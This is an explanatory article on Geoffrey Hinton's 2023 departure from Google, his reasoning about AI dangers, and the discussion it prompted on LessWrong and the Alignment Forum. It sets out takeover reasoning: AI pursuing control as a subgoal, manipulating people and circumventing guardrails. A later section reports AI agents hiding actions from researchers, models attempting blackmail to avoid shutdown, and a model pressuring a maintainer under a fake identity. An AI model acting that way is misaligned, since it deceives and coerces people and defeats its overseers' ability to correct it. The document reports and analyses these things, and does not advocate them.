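# Geoffrey Hinton's Departure from Google in May 2023 and the Reaction on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

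## What Hinton announced on 1 May 2023, and what led up to it

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Hinton, then 75, had left Google after a decade so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He believed these dangers included an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. People on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where that risk had been a main subject for years, began discussing the news the same day.

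### A career in neural networks

A neural network is a program made of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and the network learns by changing its weights. Hinton took up the idea as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972 (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*) and kept working on it through the years when most of the field had given it up.

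In 1986 Hinton and two colleagues published a paper on backpropagation, the method by which most neural networks now learn. In a conference talk on 3 May 2023 (transcript posted by the blogger paserbyp, 2023), Hinton explained the method using the example of a network that judges whether a picture shows a bird. The network's weights start out random, so its first answer is useless, such as a probability of 0.5. Backpropagation works backwards from the error through the layers, finds the small change to each weight that would raise the answer to 0.501, and makes all of those changes. Over many pictures, the lower layers come to detect edges and the higher ones beaks and eyes, though nobody designed them to do so. Several groups had discovered backpropagation, and Hinton did not claim the discovery as his own. He said the 1986 paper mattered because it showed that a network could form useful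 internal representations this way. The paper demonstrated this with a tiny language model that learned from 112 examples.

The commercial breakthrough came in 2012, when Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a network that recognised objects in photographs far more accurately than earlier programs. The three founded a company, DNNresearch, which made no products. Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind all bid for it, according to The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023), before Google bought it in 2013 for $44 million. Hinton then split his time equally between Google and the university. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and became its chief scientist. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. He did not win the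 Nobel Prize in Physics until 2024, so it did not affect how people received his warning in 2023. Even without it, his record made it hard for critics to claim that he did not understand how AI worked, though they could still dispute his views about its future.

### The resignation and the correction

Hinton gave Google notice in April 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023). Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* gives the month as March, but this looks like a mistake, since both outlets relied on the same New York Times article and VentureBeat also gives April. In the last week of April, Cade Metz, who reported the Times article, interviewed Hinton at length in the dining room of Hinton's Toronto home. That Thursday, Hinton spoke by phone with Sundar Pichai, chief executive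 of Google and its parent company Alphabet, and later declined to say what they had discussed. According to CNN, Hinton left Google the same week. The Times published the article on Monday, 1 May, when Hinton was at a house in north London. A Spectator reporter arrived there to interview him ten minutes after the news broke.

Metz wrote that Hinton had "officially joined a growing chorus of critics" who think the companies are racing toward danger, and that part of him now regretted his life's work. But Hinton told Metz that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, careful about what it released. Then Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, which threatened Google's main business, and Google hurried to deploy the same kind of system. Hinton thought the competition might be impossible to stop.

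Hinton objected on Twitter the same day that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google." He wrote that he had actually left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which had "acted very responsibly." Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) reproduces the post.

The two versions differ slightly, because Hinton's praise in the article extends only to the year before, while in the tweet it has no end date. The Spectator interview partly reconciles them. Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, quotes Hinton as saying that Google had possessed chatbots for a long time and had held them back, which only the leader in a field can do. Once Microsoft had OpenAI's chatbot, Google "had to put these things out there." On this view, Google behaved well until competition left it no choice, and the competition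 is to blame. That is a generous view of a former employer, and not everyone inside the company shared it. Popular Science cites a Bloomberg report from April 2023 in which many Google employees described "ethical lapses" in its AI work.

Hinton also disputed the report that he regretted his work. At the conference on 3 May, he said that the reporter had "tried very hard" to get him to admit regret, got "slight regrets", and then reported regrets. When Lazarus asked him the same question on the day of publication, Hinton answered, "I don't really have regrets", and defended the work as a wise choice at a time when its benefits looked certain and its risks remote. By then the stronger version was circulating, and Prakash's article had a headline about Hinton regretting his life's work.

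Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied for the company. In the statement Prakash quotes, Dean credited Hinton with "foundational breakthroughs", thanked him for a decade of contributions, and noted that Google had been among the first companies to publish AI principles. He said Google remained committed to a responsible approach and was learning about emerging risks "while also innovating boldly." In the quoted statement, he did not disagree with Hinton or mention the race with Microsoft, the only part of the article that concerned what Google was doing at the time.

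### Why Hinton left

When Lazarus asked for his reasons, Hinton called them "complicated" and put age first. At 75, he was finding technical work harder because it depends on remembering many fine details. He also wanted to praise Google, and thought praise more credible from someone the company does not pay, a point he repeated in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. His last reason was self-censorship, which he thought inevitable inside any organisation, even one that doesn't tell its staff what to say. He was blunter in an interview with MIT Technology Review, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?*, where he said he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business: "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that."

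At the conference two days later, Hinton again gave his age as a reason for leaving and added one he had not listed before. He had recently come to think that digital intelligence might learn better than the brain does. This change of mind connects his resignation to his warning, because it explains why he suddenly had something urgent to talk about. His other reasons explain only why a 75-year-old might leave a company or prefer to speak from outside it.

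Bengio, a longtime friend and collaborator, told the Financial Times, in a profile that The Irish Times carried, that Hinton "could have stayed at Google and spoken out" but that loyalty prevented it. An episode from 2018 supports Bengio's account. More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work with the US military. Hinton also objected to the work, but instead of signing he raised it privately with Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders. According to the same profile, an unnamed academic colleague persuaded Hinton to speak out about the longer-term threat.

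In later accounts, Hinton attributed his departure more to age and less to protest. In an oral history for the University of Edinburgh, he describes leaving at the end of April 2023 because he was old, and using the occasion to give a warning. When Zhao (2025) asked him in an interview about having left "to speak freely", he began by saying that he had always planned to retire at 75. In another interview that year, a podcast that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he said more briefly that leaving made it possible to talk freely at a conference. These statements are reasonably consistent if he was going to retire at about that time anyway and his new worry determined what he did with his retirement. They fit badly with the story that he gave up his career on principle, which he never told himself. His tweet of 1 May was already an attempt to head off one form of that story.

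### Warnings before the resignation

Hinton had been uneasy about the uses of AI for decades. He left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada in 1987, and Bengio recalls that he did so partly because he was uncomfortable with military funding and the use of AI in war. This is a worry about misuse, which means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. Misalignment is a different problem, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. It can happen even if everyone involved means well.

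Both worries came up in a conversation between Hinton and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had written a book arguing that a superintelligent machine might escape human control. Raffi Khatchadourian overheard them at the Royal Society in London and described the exchange in *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), his profile of Bostrom for The New Yorker. Hinton, who was there to give the keynote, told Bostrom not to expect true AI before 2070 and said he was in "the camp that is hopeless." Bostrom asked whether that meant AI would not be a force for good, and Hinton replied that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said that there were the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too ..." The answer reminded Khatchadourian of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb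 and said that scientists go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet" and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

Hinton's answers to Bostrom were about misuse. But when Khatchadourian asked a little later whether people could control an AI, Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said that biology lets babies control their mothers, but that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He used almost the same comparison with Lazarus eight years later. He also told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat" until recently. The 2015 conversation shows that he already doubted people could control a superior intelligence, but he didn't expect one before 2070, so the doubt did not call for any action.

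By early 2023 the date had moved, and Hinton was saying so publicly while still working for Google. Brook Silva-Braga of CBS interviewed Hinton at the Vector Institute in Toronto on 1 March, and CBS News' *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential* (2023) appeared on 25 March, five weeks before the resignation became public. When Silva-Braga asked for the chances of AI wiping out humanity, Hinton joked that they were somewhere between zero and 100 per cent, then said "not inconceivable" and "That's all I'll say." The report gives only the "not inconceivable" part, but a LessWrong post, *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, transcribes the full reply. Hinton added that sensible people would try to develop AI so that this did not happen, but worried about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible." Hinton had just been talking about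 Vladimir Putin and autonomous weapons, so misuse was still prominent in the answer.

On 1 May Hinton told Lazarus that there was "a significant chance" of AI wiping out humanity, a much stronger statement than he had made in the CBS interview. The end of self-censorship may explain some of the difference, but Hinton also described a real change of mind over those same months, and the two explanations are hard to separate. He had already spoken about extinction in the CBS interview, though only briefly, while he was employed at Google.

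Hinton also did not sign the main public appeal of that spring, the pause letter of March 2023. The letter asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it (Goudarzi, 2023), including Bengio. Metz wrote that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public before leaving, which explains the missing signature. But Hinton still rejected the proposal after leaving, and told Reuters in the week of the announcement that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", according to Fortune (2023). Hinton told the BBC that China would get a big lead if American laboratories stopped, and that in the short term AI would bring far more benefit than risk, "so I don't think we should stop developing this stuff."

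This is hard to reconcile with Hinton's remark to Metz that companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it", which is close to what the letter asked for. Perhaps Hinton meant that remark as a statement of what would be wise, and the others as a judgement of what governments and companies would do. But the BBC answer is also about what people should do, which counts against that reading. In the first week of May 2023 Hinton had a firm view of the danger but had not settled on a remedy, and said at the time, "I'm not sure there is a solution."

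### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is a public discussion site on reasoning and AI risk, where anyone may post. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, founded it in 2009 with essays from an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias, according to the EA Forum's entry on the site. LessWrong once described itself as a community for the study of human rationality, with a side interest in technology and the long-term future.

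The Alignment Forum is narrower than LessWrong. It opened in 2018 as a place for technical research on alignment, the problem of getting powerful AI systems to act on human values. The LessWrong team runs it on the same software and database as LessWrong. According to its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, only about 50 to 100 approved members can post there directly, and even professional alignment researchers do not qualify automatically. Everyone else can submit a piece for review, or post it on LessWrong and hope a member promotes it.

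News therefore tends to appear on LessWrong first. Hinton's departure appeared there on 1 May in *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, a linkpost (a forum post that links to an outside article for discussion). The post quoted Metz's article and, directly below, Hinton's correction.

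## What Hinton said the dangers were, and the reasoning behind them

In the first week of May 2023, Hinton warned that AI could soon cause harms such as convincing fakes and lost jobs, and that people might lose control to systems smarter than they are. He usually dealt with the near-term harms briefly. Most of his reasoning concerned the loss of control, and at the EmTech Digital conference on 3 May he said this was the alarm he was ringing.

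### The near-term worries

Hinton expected the internet to fill up with fake text, pictures and videos that ordinary people could not tell from real ones. He thought people might eventually use the technology to sway opinion in wars or elections, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He also feared autonomous weapons. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, quotes him as saying that Vladimir Putin "wouldn't hesitate" to build highly intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians. Hinton suggested an international agreement like the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997. But Hamilton notes that investigators found Syria had probably used chlorine and sarin two decades later, so such a treaty might limit the danger without ending it. Newser quotes Hinton telling the New York Times that it is hard to see how to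 "prevent the bad actors from using it for bad things."

Hinton's one example of the threat to jobs was someone he knew who answered letters of complaint to a health service. ChatGPT had cut the time for each letter from 25 minutes to five. He expected changes like this to raise productivity greatly, but feared they would put people out of work and make the rich richer, which would make society more violent. He thought a basic income might help. He blamed politics more than the technology, and said he was no expert on the subject. The AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell complained in Fortune (2023) that he was "skipping over" more immediate problems.

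All of these harms depend on how people choose to use AI or share its benefits, whereas loss of control depends on those choices only partly, if at all. When the interviewer at EmTech asked whether a world without bad actors would be safe, Hinton said it would be safer, but he didn't know whether it would be safe.

### Why digital systems might learn better than brains

For most of his career, Hinton thought neural networks were poor imitations of the brain that would improve as they became more like it. In early 2023 he changed his mind. He later told a panel at CBMM, a research centre on intelligence at MIT, that this happened while he was thinking about analog computing as a way to save energy. Analog hardware, like a brain, can run on very little power, but no two pieces of it behave exactly alike. Digital hardware uses a lot of energy and has to be made very carefully, but it can run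 many copies of a network with exactly the same weights.

In the talk, which Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future* transcribes, Hinton imagined 10,000 copies of a model, each looking at different data. Each copy works out how it would change the weights to fit its own data, and then they all change their weights by the average of these proposals. If *K* is the number of copies, *w* the list of weights they all start with, and Δ*w*ₖ the change proposed by copy *k*, then every copy ends the round with

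$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta w_k$$

If a weight is 0.3, and 6,000 of the 10,000 copies compute an increase of 0.002 while the other 4,000 compute a decrease of 0.001, the average change is (6,000 × 0.002 − 4,000 × 0.001) ÷ 10,000 = 0.0008, so the weight becomes 0.3008 in every copy. A model the size Hinton attributed to GPT-4 has about a trillion weights, and all of them are updated this way. If each copy has been trained on 100 different pages, every copy now has weights shaped by a million pages. The 10,000 copies and the trillion weights are Hinton's numbers, and the rest are illustrative.

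Companies do train large models in much this way, but Hinton's description, "whenever one of them learns anything all the others know it", is a little too strong. If only one copy produces a change, averaging across 10,000 copies makes that change 10,000 times smaller, so data that only one copy has processed has very little effect. The copies also share what they learn only during training. ChatGPT in 2023 did not change its weights while people were talking to it.

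People cannot share knowledge this way. If Hinton learns quantum mechanics, he cannot copy his weights into someone else's brain, because the two brains are wired differently, so he has to explain it slowly in words. In a later interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimated that copies of an AI model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they share. At an illustrative rate of 40 bits a second, saying that much aloud would take about 800 years.

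Hinton explained why the amount of data matters by comparing a doctor who has seen 1,000 patients with one who has seen 100 million. The second would notice patterns, especially in rare diseases, that the first could never see.

He also compared the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections with GPT-4's, which he put at between half a trillion and a trillion. Yet he told MIT Technology Review that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, and at EmTech he raised this to about a thousand times. He concluded that backpropagation may be a much better learning algorithm than whatever the brain uses. TIME wrote in a 2023 profile that models might reach 100 trillion connections in less than five years.

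This part of the argument is much weaker than the part about sharing. Taken literally, a thousand times the knowledge in a hundredth of the connections means 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection, but nobody has a unit for measuring knowledge, and OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4. The model had also read far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which explains much of its knowledge without assuming a better algorithm. Researchers had long objected that neural networks need much more data than people do to learn the same thing. Hamilton reports Hinton's answer that systems like GPT-4 learn new things very quickly once they are trained. That is true of examples a user includes in a prompt, but the model learns from those without backpropagation, so they are poor evidence that backpropagation learns better than the brain. Hinton said only that it "may be" better.

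### Understanding, and the revised timeline

A knowledgeable system might not be dangerous if it cannot reason. Hinton tested GPT-4's reasoning with a puzzle about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to paint the blue rooms yellow. Hinton thought this showed impressive common sense, which had been very hard to achieve in earlier AI, and put the model's reasoning at an IQ of 80 or 90.

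Yann LeCun, a fellow Turing laureate who was then at Meta, disagreed with this kind of conclusion. He thought language models have only a shallow grasp of the world because they learn from text alone. When an EmTech audience member raised the same objection, Hinton said he found it hard to believe a model could solve the paint puzzle without understanding the words. He agreed that a chatbot is not grounded in the physical world, but pointed out that Google had already connected such models to robots that could, when asked to close a drawer, reach for the handle and close it. He added that researchers in the 1970s had credited a program with understanding because it could put a red block in a green box on request, but dropped this criterion once neural networks could meet it.

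A single puzzle is weak evidence, and closing a drawer does not show how deep the understanding goes. But Hinton also made a checkable prediction when another listener doubted that AI could ever do thought experiments as Einstein did. He compared chatbots with AlphaZero, a chess program that judges positions, suggests promising moves and then looks many moves ahead. He said chatbots could already judge and suggest but could not yet look ahead, adding, "that will come." Sixteen months later, in September 2024, OpenAI released a model that reasons at length before it answers.

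Hinton had once thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. On 3 May he answered a question about this on Twitter: "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence." That range runs from 2028 to 2043, decades earlier than the date he had given Bostrom. He added that he might be "totally wrong" about digital intelligence overtaking people, and that because nobody knew, people should worry now. He gave no calculation for the range, which is an expert's judgement based on the sharing argument and his surprise at GPT-4.

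Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies how people and machines form concepts, questioned whether AI researchers were the right experts to ask. She suggested on Twitter asking cognitive scientists, who "actually know something about human intelligence." Hinton replied, "I am a cognitive scientist." He was right, but his reply addressed only his credentials, not whether other cognitive scientists agreed with him or what it would mean for a machine to be generally smarter than a person.

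### Why a smarter system would take control

Hinton accepted the interviewer's point that greater intelligence does not by itself give a system a reason to take over. Evolution gave people goals that they cannot easily switch off, such as avoiding injury, eating and reproducing. He cited the Shakers, a religious group that did not believe in sex and has almost died out, as an example of what happens without such goals. Digital systems did not evolve, so they do not have these goals. If their makers could put the right ones in, he said, "maybe it'll all be okay."

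Hinton worried that someone would let these systems create subgoals, which are intermediate steps toward a larger goal. He thought programs in which ChatGPT calls on ChatGPT could almost do this already. A system that sets its own subgoals would soon find that having more control helps it achieve nearly any other goal, which makes control an instrumental subgoal. Bostrom had made the same argument in his book, and it doesn't require the system to have malice or a survival instinct.

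Misuse could lead to the same result. In his BBC interview, quoted by Fortune (2023), Hinton described a "nightmare scenario" in which someone like Putin gives robots the ability to create their own subgoals. The robots may then pursue something that even the person who meant harm never wanted.

Hinton gave a good reason why control is useful, but no comparable reason why a system would pursue it so far that people could no longer correct the system. He said only that "if these things get carried away with getting more control, we're in trouble." A system might stop seeking control early if its task were limited or if its training led it to leave decisions to people. Whether training can reliably produce such a system is the alignment problem, which Hinton regarded as unsolved.

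The interviewer also said that when a chatbot made him uncomfortable, he closed his laptop. Hinton answered that a much smarter system would be able to manipulate him. It would have read every novel and all of Machiavelli, and people would be like a two-year-old who is asked to choose between peas and cauliflower and doesn't realise he can refuse both. Such a system would not need a body or access to machinery, because it could persuade people to act for it. "If you can manipulate people," he said, "you can invade a building in Washington without ever going there." People do manipulate each other this way, but it is an extrapolation to say that a machine would become good enough at it to overcome everyone who was on guard.

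Pedro Domingos, another machine-learning researcher, disagreed. He wrote on Twitter on 3 May that most AI researchers thought the notion of AI ending civilisation was "baloney." Two days later Hinton replied that for a long time most people had thought the earth was flat, and asked how Domingos planned to stop something much smarter than people from manipulating them into giving it control. The flat-earth remark shows only that majorities can be wrong. The question is a better reply because it doesn't depend on how many experts are on each side, though it assumes that someone will build such a system, which was part of what they disagreed about.

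### Why Hinton knew of no solution

Hinton wished the problem were like climate change, where the remedy is painful but everyone knows what it is. When the interviewer suggested technical guardrails, Hinton compared them to rules that a two-year-old makes for his father. The father would work out how to obey the rules and still go where he wanted. Language models can write programs, and Hinton was sure people would let them run those programs. Alignment research would also have to succeed while some people want to build robot soldiers, and under a political system that he said could not even keep assault rifles from teenage boys.

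Hinton thought the worst conceivable outcome was that humanity is "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence." He argued that digital intelligence needs too much energy and careful manufacture to have evolved by itself, so biological intelligence had to come first and build it. The machines might then keep people around for a while to run the power stations, but about what would happen after that he said only "maybe not." The machines would also be immortal in a sense, because anyone who has saved a model's weights can run it again on new hardware. This argument shows how people could become unnecessary, but it gives no reason to think the machines would then get rid of them.

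Hinton thought that stopping AI development might well be sensible, but that it was "completely naive" to expect it. He cited the rivalry with China, which he had also raised with the BBC, and said that governments would want AI for weapons and that the technology was too useful in medicine and elsewhere. He therefore thought it was "silly to sign petitions" asking for a halt. This largely reconciles his advice to Metz against scaling up with his rejection of the pause letter. His one hope was that, because an AI takeover would be bad for every country, the United States and China might cooperate to prevent it, as they had over nuclear weapons. He kept his investment in Cohere, a company that builds language models, partly because friends worked there and partly because he expected the models to be useful.

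### How Hinton's position has moved since

In July 2025 Hinton estimated a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years and compared current AI to a cute tiger cub, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He again disagreed with LeCun, this time about the level of risk, and pointed to models that had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. He usually puts the chance of human extinction in the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that this was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing.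 The bus comparison explains why a small probability can matter, but Huang had a point because it doesn't show where the 10 per cent comes from.

Hinton's argument about control has become more precise. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, but a much smarter one would realise that its makers wanted a better world for people to live in. Hinton now worries more that a system much smarter than people, even a benevolent one, will often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done."

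Hinton can also now cite real cases, which he lacked in 2023. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had instructions to exploit a software flaw, and they worked together and hid their actions from the researchers. Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’* that in November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a UK AI Security Institute test in which Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code and used a fake identity to pressure the software's maintainer. These cases support Hinton's claims that AI systems will adopt subgoals nobody gave them and will manipulate people to reach them, but they are still a long way from a system that people cannot stop.

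Hinton's views on policy have changed more than his views on the danger. In September 2026 he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures, and he called for independent evaluators to test models. In October he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in signing a letter that asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI that can hack. He had called petitions silly in 2023, but those asked for a halt, which this letter did not. In September he still said that regulation should work like a steering wheel, not brakes. By November, however, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI down. He told Kennedy there was "a significant chance" that AI would exterminate humanity, the same words he had used with Lazarus in 2023.

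That month he also said that people might have been better off never developing AI, and that it could cause a large incident within the next year or so, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems (Booth 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*). These remarks are gloomier than anything he said about his life's work in 2023, but they do not quite contradict his denial of regret, which was about whether his decisions had been reasonable at the time.

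The biggest addition is a proposed solution. In 2023 Hinton said in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* that people might be able to keep smarter machines benevolent, "but maybe not." In August 2025 he went further and proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. According to Entrepreneur, he said a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model" of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He had mentioned babies and mothers to Khatchadourian ten years earlier, but as an exception that gave little comfort.

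A superintelligent system could rewrite its own code and remove the maternal instinct. TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans* quotes Hinton's answer to this objection: the system "won't want to because it cares about us", just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their concern for their children. This works only if the system already cares enough about people. Evolution gave mothers their instincts, but by Hinton's own argument of 2023 digital systems have no built-in goals, so developers would have to create the instinct themselves, and he admitted that he did not know how. Someone like Putin could still build a system without it, though Hinton suggested that caring AIs could restrain a rogue one. In October 2026, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, he again urged developers to build in a lasting concern for people, but EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel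 Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that he now questioned whether it would survive in systems that can change their own code.

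## How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum interpreted the departure

Most people who discussed Hinton's departure on LessWrong welcomed it. Many already took the risk of extinction seriously, so they spent little time on whether he was right and argued more about what he believed, how fairly the press had reported it, and what he should do next.

### What Hinton believed

This discussion had begun in March, after the CBS interview, when people shared news articles in which Hinton called human extinction "not inconceivable", often without the rest of his answer. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* transcribed the exchange for context and drew some tentative conclusions. Hinton seemed more worried about bad actors misusing AI than about well-meaning developers accidentally building a misaligned system. It was unclear whether he put the chance of extinction above 1 per cent, or above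 10 per cent, and perhaps he had a number in mind that he didn't want to give on the record. The author considered the interview weak evidence and asked readers for anything better.

That was a fair reading at the time. When Silva-Braga asked whether Hinton shared the worry that nobody knows what a much smarter system would do, he answered "I do a bit" and turned almost at once to political systems and Putin. But in the same interview, Hinton said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, that he now thought it might take 20 years or less, and that he would not completely rule out five. His forecast had hardly changed by May, when he gave "5 to 20 years" on Twitter, but he had become much more willing to talk about what might follow.

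On 4 May, Kaj Sotala, a regular writer on LessWrong, published a post collecting better evidence of Hinton's views. He did so because he had seen people doubt that Hinton was worried at all about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The doubters thought the New York Times might have spun its interview to suit an anti-technology agenda. The post quoted several separate interviews and Hinton's own posts on Twitter. Sotala later added Hinton's argument that control is a useful subgoal, and his statement that he now thought the existential risk was "serious and fairly close."

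These quotations contradicted most of the March interpretation, because the argument about subgoals applies even if everyone involved means well. Hinton still worried about misuse, though. The March post had contrasted misuse by bad actors with accidents by good ones, but his "nightmare scenario" about Putin's robots combines misuse with accident.

Sotala also quoted Hinton on Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who had left Google in a dispute in 2020. Hinton said her concerns were not "as existentially serious" as machines taking over. One commenter saw an ellipsis after the quotation and suspected that Sotala had cut something that would have made it less dismissive, but checked the source and found that the quotation was complete.

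### Distrust of the press

A commenter on *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, Adam Shai's 1 May linkpost, pointed out that Cade Metz had also written a "somewhat infamous" article about Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger with many readers on LessWrong. Alexander took down his blog in 2020 because the Times planned to print his real name, and many of his readers thought Metz's article, published the next year, was unfair. Zvi Mowshowitz, who posts a long weekly newsletter about AI on LessWrong, brought up the same history. When Hinton corrected Metz's account of why Hinton had left Google, Mowshowitz wrote that Metz was "yet again" implying things that were not true.

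Hinton had corrected only the account of his motives and had not withdrawn any of his warning about the danger. Readers who went from distrusting Metz to doubting the warning were making the mistake that Sotala's post was meant to fix. Mowshowitz avoided that mistake and even counted Metz, a little grudgingly, as a new voice at the Times on the side of those giving warnings. He was sceptical of Metz about Google, but he accepted the article's statement that Hinton partly regretted his life's work, a claim Hinton also disputed. He praised Hinton for being willing to admit that the work had been harmful and a mistake.

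Hinton soon also complained on Twitter that CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, had run a "dishonest" headline that made him seem to say both that AI could wipe out humans and that there was money to be made in the meantime. A journalist had said the part about money. A commenter under Sotala's post took this as a reminder to practise "bounded distrust", which means working out what a news outlet can be relied on to get right even when its framing is misleading. Another asked where people were making false claims about Hinton's views, in case someone was spreading them deliberately. The replies gave little evidence of that, citing only a half-remembered Reddit discussion and at least one Facebook friend.

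### What people wanted Hinton to do

Shai commented that it had already been apparent that Hinton thought AI potentially dangerous, "but this seems significant." Some replies were harsher about Hinton's past. Hinton had told Metz that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. A commenter answered that Hinton was one of the few people who could not use that excuse. This is partly right, since he kept neural networks going through decades when few others would. But several groups discovered backpropagation, so the field would probably have had its main learning method without him. Another commenter quoted Hinton's 2015 exchange with Bostrom and concluded that he seemed "more responsible now!"

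Others discussed how Hinton could help. One commenter wanted someone from the alignment community to contact him and "coordinate messaging", because he had suddenly become the most prominent and credible public voice on AI risk. Another replied that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done this on Twitter almost immediately. The first commenter wasn't sure Hinton had seen the tweet and hoped somebody would make a more determined effort.

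A parallel linkpost on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, quoted more of what Hinton had told Metz about policy. Hinton expected the race between companies to become a global one unless governments regulated it, but feared that regulation might be impossible because nobody could tell whether a company or country was developing AI in secret. He thought this made AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. His best hope was for leading scientists to work together on ways of controlling AI. The post drew only three comments, one of which suggested that Hinton talk with Paul Christiano or another experienced alignment researcher for three hours or more.

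A long technical conversation with Christiano might have helped Hinton understand the problem better, or helped the researchers understand his view of it, but coordinating messages could have made him less useful to the people who wanted to do it. He was a credible witness partly because he had reached his view late and largely on his own, and he had just left Google so that he could speak without considering anyone else's interests. The two circles did eventually meet, and by November 2026 Christiano was speaking at the Hinton Lectures.

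Some readers were disappointed by what Hinton planned to do after leaving Google. Under Sotala's post, a commenter reported an interview in which Hinton talked about watching Netflix, spending time with his children and studying his "forward-forward" algorithm, a possible replacement for backpropagation that does not send errors backwards through the network. The commenter found this "a little sad". Someone else replied that Hinton was 75, that many people would have retired ten years earlier, and that anything he did was "supererogatory", meaning more than duty required. A further reply was that Hinton had done more than almost anyone to bring the field to this point, so it was natural to hope for more from him even if he didn't owe it.

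The disappointment was premature, since Hinton was still telling reporters more than three years later how little time Congress had left to act. The argument about duty is harder to settle. If Hinton's work helped create the danger, he may have a greater duty than an ordinary retired professor. But he did most of that work when, by his own account, the danger looked remote, and people usually have little duty to make up for harm they could not reasonably have expected.

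In his newsletter that week, Mowshowitz wrote that he was "definitely more hopeful" because Hinton had spoken up, and he understood why Hinton wanted to avoid a conflict of interest. But he complained about the resignation itself because he also wanted warnings to come from people who still worked at the companies. If everyone who becomes worried has to leave before speaking, the companies lose the employees most likely to object, and the public hears only from people who no longer know what is happening inside them. The same newsletter included some evidence that leaving was not always necessary, since Nando de Freitas, a research director at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had said he shared Hinton's concerns. Within the month, the heads of three leading laboratories had also signed the CAIS statement on extinction risk.

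### The lecture in late May

Mowshowitz wrote about Hinton again at the start of June, after the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research group in Cambridge, summarised a lecture by Hinton on Twitter. In the lecture, Hinton repeated his argument about copies sharing what they learn. Mowshowitz had just published a list of questions that he thought disagreements about AI risk depended on, and it did not include this argument. He explained that the list was about what would happen once AGI existed, not how soon it would arrive, but admitted that the argument had not occurred to him.

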